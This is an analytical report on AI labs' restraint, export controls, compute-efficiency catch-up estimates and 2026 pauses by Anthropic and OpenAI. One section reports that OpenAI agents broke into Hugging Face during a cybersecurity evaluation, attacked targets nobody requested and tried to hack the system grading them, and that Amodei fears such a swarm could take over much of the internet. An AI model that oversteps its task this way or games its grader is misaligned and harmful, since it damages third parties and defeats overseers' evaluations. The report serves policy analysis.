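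US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3 that he believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had followed the rules (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

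Renting may be the larger channel. At the same hearing, Scott cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million H100e rented from American cloud providers, but the true figure is unknown. The top of that range is implausible because, at $2 per H100e-hour, it would cost about $158 billion a year, far more than Chinese AI companies could pay. But even the bottom would equal about a third of the compute inside China.

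The US government also has more control over rented chips than over smuggled ones, because a cloud provider can cut off a customer and the government could order it to do so.

### What Chinese labs say, and how far behind they are

Some Chinese developers have named chips as a constraint. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and that money never had been. In its 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek attributes the model's narrower knowledge of the world to its having less training compute than leading closed models. Switching to Chinese chips has also been difficult. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model and that the company still served most of its output on Western hardware.

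Chinese models have stayed closer to the American frontier than the difference in chips might suggest. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI calculated from its Capabilities Index that they had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

Amodei puts the American lead at 6 to 12 months. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* puts it at 4 to 8 months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American labs stopped, because it could no longer copy their progress. The measured average falls within both ranges, near the bottom of Amodei's. The true lead could be longer than the lead in public scores if American labs are holding back stronger models, or if Chinese models do better on benchmarks than in real use.

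A lead of this length could cover a joint American pause of several months, but not the many years that Lifland thinks are needed to make the risk very small. He therefore thinks an agreement with China will probably be necessary.

### Do the controls make restraint easier or harder?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls give American labs more time, and that the labs can be careful only if they have time to spare. Amodei's plan combines slower AI development in the US with strict export controls. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei thinks the US has ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

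Supporters also warn that the gap in compute could close quickly if Washington allowed China to buy better chips. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that a cluster of Nvidia's B30A chips would cost only about 20 percent more than a B300 cluster with the same performance. Chinese labs with enough money could then match the supercomputers of American labs.

Critics think the controls have pushed Chinese companies to develop replacements for the chips they could no longer buy. Before the controls, Nvidia supplied 90 percent of China's AI compute, according to Epoch AI, and Park estimates that its share is now 8 percent. Huawei has taken much of that market and can spend the revenue on better chips. Chinese engineers have also found ways to serve more users with limited hardware, and those methods remain useful when chips become plentiful.

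Huawei gained a larger share of a Chinese market that was short of chips, and Beijing had its own reasons to favor domestic suppliers. It limited H20 imports after Washington allowed them, and did not clear the H200 deals that Washington approved. Selling more American chips now might therefore do little to slow China's chip industry, even if the controls sped it up at first. American labs can also use most of the efficient methods that Chinese labs publish, and they have more chips to use them on.

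The value of the controls depends heavily on when the most dangerous AI systems arrive. If they arrive before 2030, the controls will probably have reduced China's compute when it mattered most, and a stronger Chinese chip industry later would be a minor drawback. If they arrive in the late 2030s, the US could have lost both its lead in compute and its influence as a supplier by then. Huawei plans its first AI chip with stacked layers of logic for 2030, a design meant to get around the limits of its manufacturing machines.

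Controls could also make it harder to agree with China on a joint slowdown. When the three bills advanced in July, a Chinese embassy spokesperson told the US to stop "blocking and hobbling Chinese companies". Beijing could reasonably suspect that an American proposal to slow down was another way to keep China behind. Some cooperation has continued alongside the controls. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. But Washington had already loosened its policy on the H200 by then, so the hotline is weak evidence of how Beijing would react to stricter laws.

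Lifland wants American labs to first pause AI research to show China that they are serious, then negotiate a slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume development as slowly as the American lead allowed and look for other ways to slow China down. Amodei would keep export controls in place throughout. There is fairly strong evidence that the controls reduce China's compute, but very little on whether they make Beijing more or less willing to agree to a slowdown.

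### The controls do not restrain American labs

Suppose China is the only competitor outside the US, and one American lab leads the next by nine weeks, the median lead in recent years. The table shows how long a six-month pause would delay the frontier if every lab that did not pause kept its previous speed.

| Who pauses for six months | Delay if China is four months behind | Delay if China is eight months behind |
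|---|---|---|
| Only the leading American lab | 9 weeks | 9 weeks |
| All American labs | 4 months | 6 months |

Doubling China's lag gives a lab that pauses alone no extra time before it is overtaken, because another American lab overtakes it first. If the American labs pause together, it gives them two more months before a Chinese lab overtakes them.

In a shortage, the controls may even give the leader's American rivals more compute. The Institute for Progress makes a version of this point in favor of controls, arguing that when factories cannot meet demand, chips sold to China are unavailable to other customers. A tenth of Nvidia's 2026 output would be 2.3 million H100e, more than OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If Chinese companies would otherwise have bought those chips, the controls leave most of them for buyers in the US and allied countries, including labs that could use them for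 a large jump.

Export controls also don't rule out a large jump in China. China has nearly twenty times the 100,000 H100e needed to finish a 10^26 FLOP training run in a month, and the government could pool chips from several companies. A shortage of compute limits the run itself less than it limits the experiments that make the run worthwhile and the number of times a lab can retry if it fails. Chinese labs are therefore weak rivals for the lead, but any count of labs that could attempt a jump should include a few of them.

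### Would slowing American labs slow China too?

The AI Futures Project argues that a slowdown in the US would also slow China, in reply to the usual objection to American restraint, that China would keep going. Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from through distillation, and fewer new methods to copy or steal. If Chinese labs still came close to overtaking, the American labs could speed up again. On this view, the US could slow down for at most a year or so without China's cooperation.

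Poor security strengthens the argument for restraint. The AI Futures Project thinks American labs are far from able to keep out a determined foreign government. If they raced to build superhuman AI, China might steal it soon afterwards, erasing their lead. A lab that slowed down and improved its security would lose some of its lead now, but could have a longer one when its models became most dangerous.

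The weak point is the estimate of how much Chinese progress depends on American labs. Gan's 80 percent figure rests on the AI Futures Project's own scenario, so it isn't an independent check. Chinese labs also publish original methods, and a pause would give them a reason to do more of their own research. That research would need a lot of compute, so a chip shortage would probably slow Chinese labs most when they had nothing left to copy.

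## Do falling training costs make one lab's restraint pointless?

Falling training costs limit how long one lab can keep a capability to itself, but they don't make its restraint pointless. A lab with a third of the leader's compute probably needs several months to match what the leader can do today. Passing the leader also takes a research program that few companies can afford. The leader's restraint can make a difference for those months, and for longer if rivals can't easily learn from its methods and models.

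### Cheaper to follow, more expensive to lead

The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls every year, because chips improve and researchers find methods that need less compute. Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. But the cost of reaching the frontier has risen. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020 and reportedly up to $100 million on GPT-4.

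*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains how the same improvements produce two effects. Better chips provide more compute per dollar, and better algorithms get more performance from the same compute. Both lower the cost of reaching a given level of performance (the "access effect") and raise the performance achievable on a given budget (the "performance effect").

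Suppose a large developer, a mid-sized company and an individual all benefit from the same fall in training costs. The large developer reaches a new capability first, the company later and the individual later still. By the time the others reach it, the large developer has more advanced capabilities. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to keep discovering new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else to get them after a delay.

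In practice the largest developers gain even more than this, because they also increase their budgets fastest, keep their best methods secret and sometimes design their own chips. The gap narrows on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget now gives little advantage there. Frontier models do not seem close to a ceiling on most of the work people want from them.

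The model assumes that the leader uses every improvement it can. A leader that holds back gives up the performance effect, while the access effect continues for everyone else. Its rivals then have a fixed level of capability to match, and they will eventually reach it. The time this takes depends on how much less compute they have and how quickly the compute requirement falls.

### How fast the compute requirement falls

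The most useful recent estimate is about sixfold a year, from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They combined results from 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of capability, the same approach that Epoch AI uses for its Capabilities Index. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute:

C = s ln F + b

Here C is a model's capability, F is its training compute in FLOP, s is the gain from extra compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of s comes from comparing Llama models of different sizes that Meta had trained with the same methods. The average across three generations of Llama was 0.168. With that value, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so a year of better methods reduced the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

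The estimate is very uncertain because s comes from only three families of four models each. The first Llama family alone gives a fivefold yearly gain, Llama 2 gives fourfold and Llama 3.1 gives twentyfold. The full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The central estimate implies that a lab with constant training compute would improve by about 0.3 units a year on this scale, while the frontier improved by 0.55. By that measure, better methods accounted for slightly more than half of the progress.

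An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), found that better methods brought a gain of about 20,000-fold over nine years, or threefold a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) combines that rate with chips that deliver 1.3 times as much computing per dollar each year, which together cut the cost of a given capability about 900-fold in five years. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projects a similar fall of a thousandfold over the same period. If methods improved sixfold a year instead of threefold, the fall would be nearly 30,000-fold. None of these five-year figures is very reliable, because small differences in the yearly rate compound quickly.

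Small developers may benefit less than the averages suggest, because some methods help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to predict text moderately well, and 29 times as much to predict it better. However, a better procedure for adjusting the weights seemed to help about equally at every scale. Ho and colleagues assume that each improvement helps equally at every scale, because they had too little data to test the alternative.

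A yearly figure for efficiency gains also depends partly on how much a company's training compute grew that year. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model in 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching it with the company's 2025 methods would have taken 10^26 FLOP, so efficiency seems to have improved 3.3-fold. But if the company had used its 2026 methods with only the 10^25 FLOP it used in 2025, the gain might have been 2.5-fold. A follower that adds no chips would get the smaller gain. Davidson thinks the difference is probably small in practice, because companies likely measure their progress every few months, before their compute has grown much.

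### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose a follower has 1/k as much compute as the leader but uses the same methods, and those methods become g times more efficient each year. The follower can match the leader's present model once efficiency has improved k-fold, which takes ln k / ln g years. If the follower's compute also grows by a factor of c each year, the time falls to ln k / (ln g + ln c).

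| Yearly gain in efficiency | A third of the leader's compute, constant | A tenth, constant | A third, growing fourfold a year | A tenth, growing fourfold a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12 months | 25 months | 5 months | 11 months |
| 6-fold | 7 months | 15 months | 4 months | 9 months |
| 20-fold | 4 months | 9 months | 3 months | 6 months |

These times are estimates of L, the longest delay that a leader can cause by pausing. They grow only with the logarithm of k, so increasing the leader's compute from three times a rival's to ten times only about doubles its lead.

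The most important assumption is that every lab gets new methods at the same time. If new methods reach the follower d years late, the catch-up time becomes (ln k + d ln g) / (ln g + ln c). Suppose the yearly gain is sixfold (g = 6), and the follower has a third of the leader's compute (k = 3) but grows it fourfold a year (c = 4). A six-month delay then raises the catch-up time from four months to between seven and eight. If the follower's compute doesn't grow, the delay adds the full six months. Keeping methods secret can therefore protect a leader as much as having several times as many chips.

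The formula also assumes that both labs use the same share of their compute for the final run, that methods work equally well at every scale, and that efficiency keeps improving when the leader stops. It leaves out data and staff skill.

Compute estimates for the end of 2025 allow a rough check of the formula. OpenAI had 2.8 times as much compute as SpaceXAI, 1.75 times as much as Meta's lab and about 1.5 times as much as Anthropic. With a sixfold efficiency gain and fourfold compute growth, the formula puts SpaceXAI four months behind OpenAI, Meta two months and Anthropic six weeks. By July 2026, SpaceXAI and Meta were about seven months behind, while Anthropic was level. The formula is therefore more useful for judging whether a much smaller lab needs months or years to catch up than for ranking labs of similar size.

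### Frontier models below 10^26 FLOP

In December 2026, Anthropic's Kaplan wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 FLOP. He said algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but he also called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

A final training run uses only a small part of a lab's compute. At typical rental prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, less than 1.5 percent of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Labs also need large amounts of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Anthropic's published loss curves. The experiments produce the methods that make the final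 run cheap. Research therefore needs more compute even while each model needs less, as Barnett's catalog of pretraining innovations also suggests.

The usual way of counting FLOP also leaves out some of the compute a model depends on, so a model can seem to need less compute than it does. Epoch AI points out that regulators often add up pretraining and post-training compute but ignore the compute used by other models to generate training data or score the new model's answers. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining.

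A new method can also produce a large jump in capability with little extra compute. OpenAI probably built o1, its first reasoning model, by adding reinforcement learning to GPT-4o. Epoch AI thinks this took less than 10 percent of the compute used to pretrain GPT-4o. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o scored 48 percent and o1 scored 77 percent, partly because o1 could also compute for longer before answering. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index.

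Kaplan's statement covers most Claude models, so the strongest ones may have used more than 10^26 FLOP, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. In Nesov's example, Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and methods have since become three times as efficient. Another lab with those methods could then match Fable 5 with 10^26 FLOP, but would need more to match Fable 5.2. These numbers are guesses, but the example shows why the disclosure does not mean that anyone with 10^26 FLOP can reach today's frontier.

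The disclosure does change what can be inferred from compute about who could make a large jump. Many organizations have enough chips for a run of 10^26 FLOP, as the earlier calculation with 100,000 H100e showed, but most lack methods good enough to reach the frontier with it. A lab's research compute is still a fair guide to whether it can develop such methods, but a poor guide to whether it could use someone else's. If a leading lab's methods leaked, the number of labs able to make a large jump could rise quickly, even if none of them bought more chips.

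A lab can also make a sudden gain in capability without more chips by applying methods that have built up unused. After a year of research with no new frontier model, those methods could be worth a sixfold increase in training compute, and tracking the lab's chip purchases would not reveal the gain in advance.

Fixed compute thresholds have the same weakness. Two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, use 10^26 FLOP to identify the models they cover. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. If the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold each year, a threshold of 10^26 would have to drop to about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two to keep covering equally capable models. backslashN worries that international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing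 clusters will miss smaller clusters that have become dangerous.

### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek's V3 model is the best-known example of low reported training costs. In December 2024, the company reported that training V3 took 2.788 million hours of computing on Nvidia H800 chips, which came to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Many people took this as the cost of competing with American labs.

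DeepSeek said in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis estimated in early 2025 that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, nearly 300 times the reported cost of the run. Both figures can be right, because the smaller one covers two months' use of some chips rather than the purchase of servers for a whole research program.

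The figure also left out what other companies had spent on work that DeepSeek learned from. DeepSeek could read published research and study OpenAI's products, which showed that certain approaches worked. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had also trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If so, OpenAI had paid for part of the capability of V3 or its successor.

That successor, R1, is V3's base model with added training in reasoning. For an experimental version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek trained the base model further using only reinforcement learning, with about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek published the method and the weights, so other developers could build on both.

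Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that DeepSeek's R1 matched what the best publicly available closed model had achieved 130 days earlier. DeepSeek showed that a skilled follower could reach a recent frontier cheaply, but not how much it would have cost to reach that level first.

### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, can save a follower more compute than better training methods alone. Inside a lab, the small model is usually trained on the probabilities the larger model assigns to every possible next piece of text, which contain much more information than the text itself. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent as much training compute. Meta used the same approach to train the smaller Llama 4 models from Behemoth.

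A rival normally sees only the teacher model's answers, so distillation works less well for it than for the lab that built the teacher. But those answers can still serve as worked examples for many kinds of tasks, and the rival pays only for the answers and its own training. The teacher's developer has already paid for the research and the large training run.

Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from the data behind the sixfold estimate, so a follower that distills could catch up faster than the formula predicts. Distillation would be less help in passing the leader, since a student model mostly learns what its teacher can already do. To go further, the follower would need its own reinforcement learning or other new methods.

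Frontier methods now spread less through publication than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and training in 2019, but revealed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues wrote that year that frontier methods were spreading mainly through leaks, independent discovery and employees who changed companies. Chinese developers still publish a lot, and anyone can use what they publish, including the leading American labs.

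Stealing weights is the fastest way to get a frontier model, because the thief doesn't have to train anything. The compute gap then matters only for running and improving the model. Pilz and colleagues list competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. If stolen methods can produce a frontier model using around 10^26 FLOP of training compute, they may now be almost as useful as stolen weights to a company or government with plenty of chips.

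### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models show how long a capability stays out of reach for people who cannot train a large model. Raschka measured this lag for several important releases, using an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. He counted from the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high as the open model to the day the open model's weights became public.

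| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best open-weight model, and a closed model had reached its score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro was released, and it had grown only because 29 days had passed since then. It will keep growing until a better open-weight model comes out.

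Other measures give a somewhat longer lag. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from Epoch AI's index and estimates 4.4 months itself, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Mozilla favors open models, but its estimate is close to Epoch AI's. The gap is wider in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* finds that GLM-5.3, by the Chinese company Z.ai, scores as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier.

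All these figures compare released models, so they understate how far ahead the labs' private models are. According to 机器之心, Anthropic had an internal model in September 2026 that scored 181.8 on its capability index. Fable 5.2, its best released model in early December, scored 179.4.

Even so, the lag is short for the amount of compute involved. Under the central assumptions, the formula gives a 93-day lag for a developer with slightly less than half the leader's compute. Moonshot almost certainly has much less than that. Its methods may be unusually efficient, it may learn from stronger models through distillation, or its models may do better on benchmarks than in real use. The lag alone cannot show which explanation matters most.

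Withholding a model may therefore prevent misuse only temporarily. If other labs keep advancing, anyone may be able to download a comparable one within three to seven months. That could still be enough time to fix software weaknesses the withheld model has found, but developers cannot take back weights once people have copied them.

Open-weight models also let a weak lab jump far beyond its own previous model. The lab could download a much more capable model and add its own reinforcement learning. The frontier might not move, but the lab would be responsible for a model much stronger than any it had studied. It could learn from the original developer's safety work, but further training might change the model in ways the developer's work did not cover.

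### Which routes shrink when the leader holds back

The effect of restraint on followers depends on whether the leader stops training stronger models or trains them and delays their release.

| How followers catch up | Leader stops training stronger models | Leader trains them but delays release |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Shrinks if the leader also slows its research or publishes less | Shrinks only if the leader also delays its papers |
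| Distillation | Shrinks as rivals exhaust what they can learn from current models | Shrinks immediately |
| Open-weight models | Shrinks to the extent that their developers learn from the leader | Shrinks to the same extent |
| Theft of weights | Thieves have no stronger model to steal | Thieves can still steal the new model |
| Staff who change companies | Continues | Continues |
| Followers' own research and chip purchases | Continues | Continues |

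Delaying a model's release protects well against distillation but not against theft. If the delayed model is much more capable than anything on the market, it may be a more attractive target. A leading lab that stops training avoids this problem.

One lab's restraint reduces distillation much less when the leading labs are close together. If Anthropic delays a model and OpenAI releases an equally strong one, followers can distill OpenAI's model instead. A lab can therefore slow its followers this way only if it is well ahead or the other leading labs hold back too.

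Withholding the leader's methods and models delays a follower less if the follower's supply of chips is growing. Suppose a follower has a third of the leader's compute, and losing access to those methods and models reduces its yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to twofold. If its compute stays constant, it needs 19 months to catch up instead of seven. If its compute grows fourfold a year, it needs about six months instead of four.

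## What happened when labs held back in 2026?

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, asked all AI labs in an open letter to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Thousands of people signed it, including Elon Musk and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. No leading lab announced a pause, and Musk founded xAI the same year. OpenAI was probably far enough ahead to delay the frontier by pausing alone. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not start for some time. OpenAI could therefore have announced a six-month pause without giving up much, and outsiders would have struggled to tell whether it had changed its plans.

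By 2026 the leading labs were much closer together and more willing to hold back. Anthropic withheld a model in April, OpenAI paused training in August, and Anthropic announced in November that it had postponed its next large training run. Rivals kept releasing new models after the first two decisions, and the third was announced only days ago.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company decided against a general release and instead gave access to several dozen organizations that build or maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool.

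Anthropic had already trained Mythos, and Anthropic and its partners kept using it, so withholding the model did not lower the frontier. The decision only limited who could misuse or distill it.

The best publicly available models also kept improving. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 the same month, and OpenAI released the record-setting GPT-5.5 Pro. OpenAI copied part of Anthropic's approach by offering a cybersecurity version of GPT-5.4 only to vetted users, but it continued to release stronger general models.

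By November 9 Anthropic had released a later version, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Rojas lists among its publicly available models. The public therefore waited at most seven months for a Mythos model. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by about seven months on cybersecurity tasks, so most of the benefit of holding back had to come from defenders fixing flaws in the meantime.

### OpenAI pauses after the Hugging Face break-in

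OpenAI held back in August because a large group of its agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) had broken into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. Amodei describes them as a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to attack and tried to hack the system grading it.

OpenAI stopped training for two weeks and added security controls, as Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune on August 18. It also delayed its next model, Astra, by about three months at most, since Astra was on the market by early November. The commenter RogerDearnaley puts OpenAI's slowdown at around six weeks, without giving a source, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a LessWrong discussion started by StanislavKrym (2026).

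Anthropic did not slow down at the same time. It released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, Claude Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. It had invited METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to examine its internal data from mid-August to late October. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). On benchmarks, Anthropic seemed to have made as much progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

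METR gave several reasons for caution, including that the speed-up might apply only to tasks specified well enough for a program or a model to grade, and that its own staff disagreed about some of the evidence. Even so, a rival was clearly moving fast while OpenAI dealt with its accident. OpenAI and Anthropic had been within a point of each other on Epoch AI's index in July, so OpenAI probably had little or no lead. If so, a two-week pause by either lab would have delayed the frontier very little.

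The August pause is also weak evidence about how willing labs are to hold back by choice. A company whose agents have just attacked an outside platform needs to repair its systems, and it has legal and commercial reasons to do so whatever its rivals do.

No other lab is known to have copied the training pause, but a way of checking restraint gained support within days. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it. Anthropic did not stop training, but it committed to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents. Altman said he supported the idea. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs but noted that other forces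 were still pushing for acceleration.

### Anthropic delays its next model

On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He said no incident had prompted the decision and the company wanted better alignment and protection for its model weights before training the next generation. Anthropic will extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January.

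The announcement also covered other kinds of restraint. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Rojas adds that the pause was to last until the company had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. Anthropic also limited internal use of one frontier model until it had done more testing. In what it calls an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research into making future models more capable.

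Anthropic withdrew no existing models and continued its smaller-scale research. Amodei says in a footnote that this research will make up some, but far from all, of the delay. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report, the company planned to use the extra time to find and fix security flaws, set up restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and replace outside software with its own. It also planned to clean up its pretraining data and reinforcement learning tasks, since flaws in either can teach a model bad behavior.

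Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related work, after earlier shifting dozens indefinitely. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the larger group includes several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. These transfers could keep slowing capability research after the delay ends, because people who have changed jobs are harder to move back than chips.

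The six-week delay evidently did not frighten shareholders who had bought Anthropic's stock for growth. Anthropic had listed its shares on November 19, raising $81 billion, and they rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement, according to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's trading cannot show that investors liked the delay, and Nolan notes that rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend, which may also have moved the price.

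No rival had announced a matching delay by early December, but that was too early to draw conclusions. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI also wants the industry to slow down, though that doesn't mean it would slow down alone.

The delay is also small compared with how much Anthropic has sped up. If the company is progressing at twice its earlier rate, then even after stopping all progress for six weeks, it would have advanced about 1.8 times as far over the year as it used to. It stopped much less than that, and METR's findings suggest that the delay did not affect the main source of the speed-up. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that Anthropic's own models were speeding up the research.

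### Why Amodei acts alone

Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down and presents Anthropic's measures as first steps toward rules for everyone. In his September essay, he gave two reasons for urgency. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was his fear that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

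He also thinks extra time is more useful than it used to be. In his view, the 2023 letter came too early, but today's models show both how to build AI well and how it can go wrong. He thinks another year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if labs spent the time on alignment.

Both essays rely on what Amodei calls a race to the top. He argues that a company can put pressure on others to adopt responsible practices by showing that they are workable. In his November essay, he says that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

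This is plausible for practices that are easy to copy. A rival that publishes a risk assessment or lets in outside evaluators can attract staff without losing much ground. But when the leader delays training, a rival gains ground by not doing the same, so the hiring effect would have to outweigh that gain. Amodei's evidence for the effect is his own recollection of conversations with recruits. Mowshowitz, who generally likes the effect, suggests that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may cite the practices they expect the company to value, and so give rivals a false idea of what matters to recruits.

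Mowshowitz also argues that while Anthropic's example spreads its safety practices, its effort to stay in the lead encourages rivals to race toward superintelligence too. Amodei concedes that a company can raise other companies' standards without being first. If so, Anthropic could lose some of its lead without losing all of its influence, which makes longer restraint easier to defend.

Amodei argues that a six-week delay is a real sacrifice because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with the typical nine-week lead in public benchmark scores. But small gaps also limit what the delay can achieve. If Anthropic were level with OpenAI, the delay would be just as big a sacrifice but would slow the frontier very little.

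Amodei rejects a complete halt because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that it can be built safely. RogerDearnaley gives a rough numerical version of the argument. Suppose AI has an 80 percent chance of going well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60 percent if another lab does. If Anthropic stopped and another lab took its place, the chance of a good outcome would fall by 20 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and a company is likely to overrate its own carefulness. Even if the numbers were right, they would be a reason not to give up the race. They give little reason to avoid delays that are short enough for Anthropic to stay ahead, or that leave it level with a rival it trusts.

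Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, argues that Anthropic is holding back too little. Amodei wants a law requiring labs to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one, but Anthropic will wait only 14 days until other labs are bound too. Häggström thinks a company that may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that, whatever its competitors do. His argument is strongest if Anthropic's own models are the main danger. If a rival would build something equally dangerous at almost the same time, a longer wait by Anthropic would delay the danger much less.

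### The commitments Anthropic dropped in February

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, committed the company to pause training or deployment if its models became dangerous faster than it could develop safeguards, regardless of what other labs did. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped its unilateral commitments to pause.

Anthropic cited competition as its reason. It argued that if one developer paused development to improve its safeguards while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

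If Anthropic has a significant lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, the new policy calls for it to delay development as needed until it can make that argument or has used up its lead. This stopping point is close to the limit in the simple model, so under the policy Anthropic would delay for about as long as delaying alone would work, provided it judges its lead correctly and is honest about it.

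November's delay fits this policy better than it fits the old one. Anthropic chose the length, can end the delay when it is satisfied, and has not committed to repeating it. This flexibility is useful because a lab that has promised to stop in all circumstances may fall far behind and lose its influence. But it also weakens the effect on rivals. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, competitors slow down when a company credibly commits to moving more cautiously. Anthropic dropped one set of promises in February, so it will find it harder to convince rivals that it would keep another.

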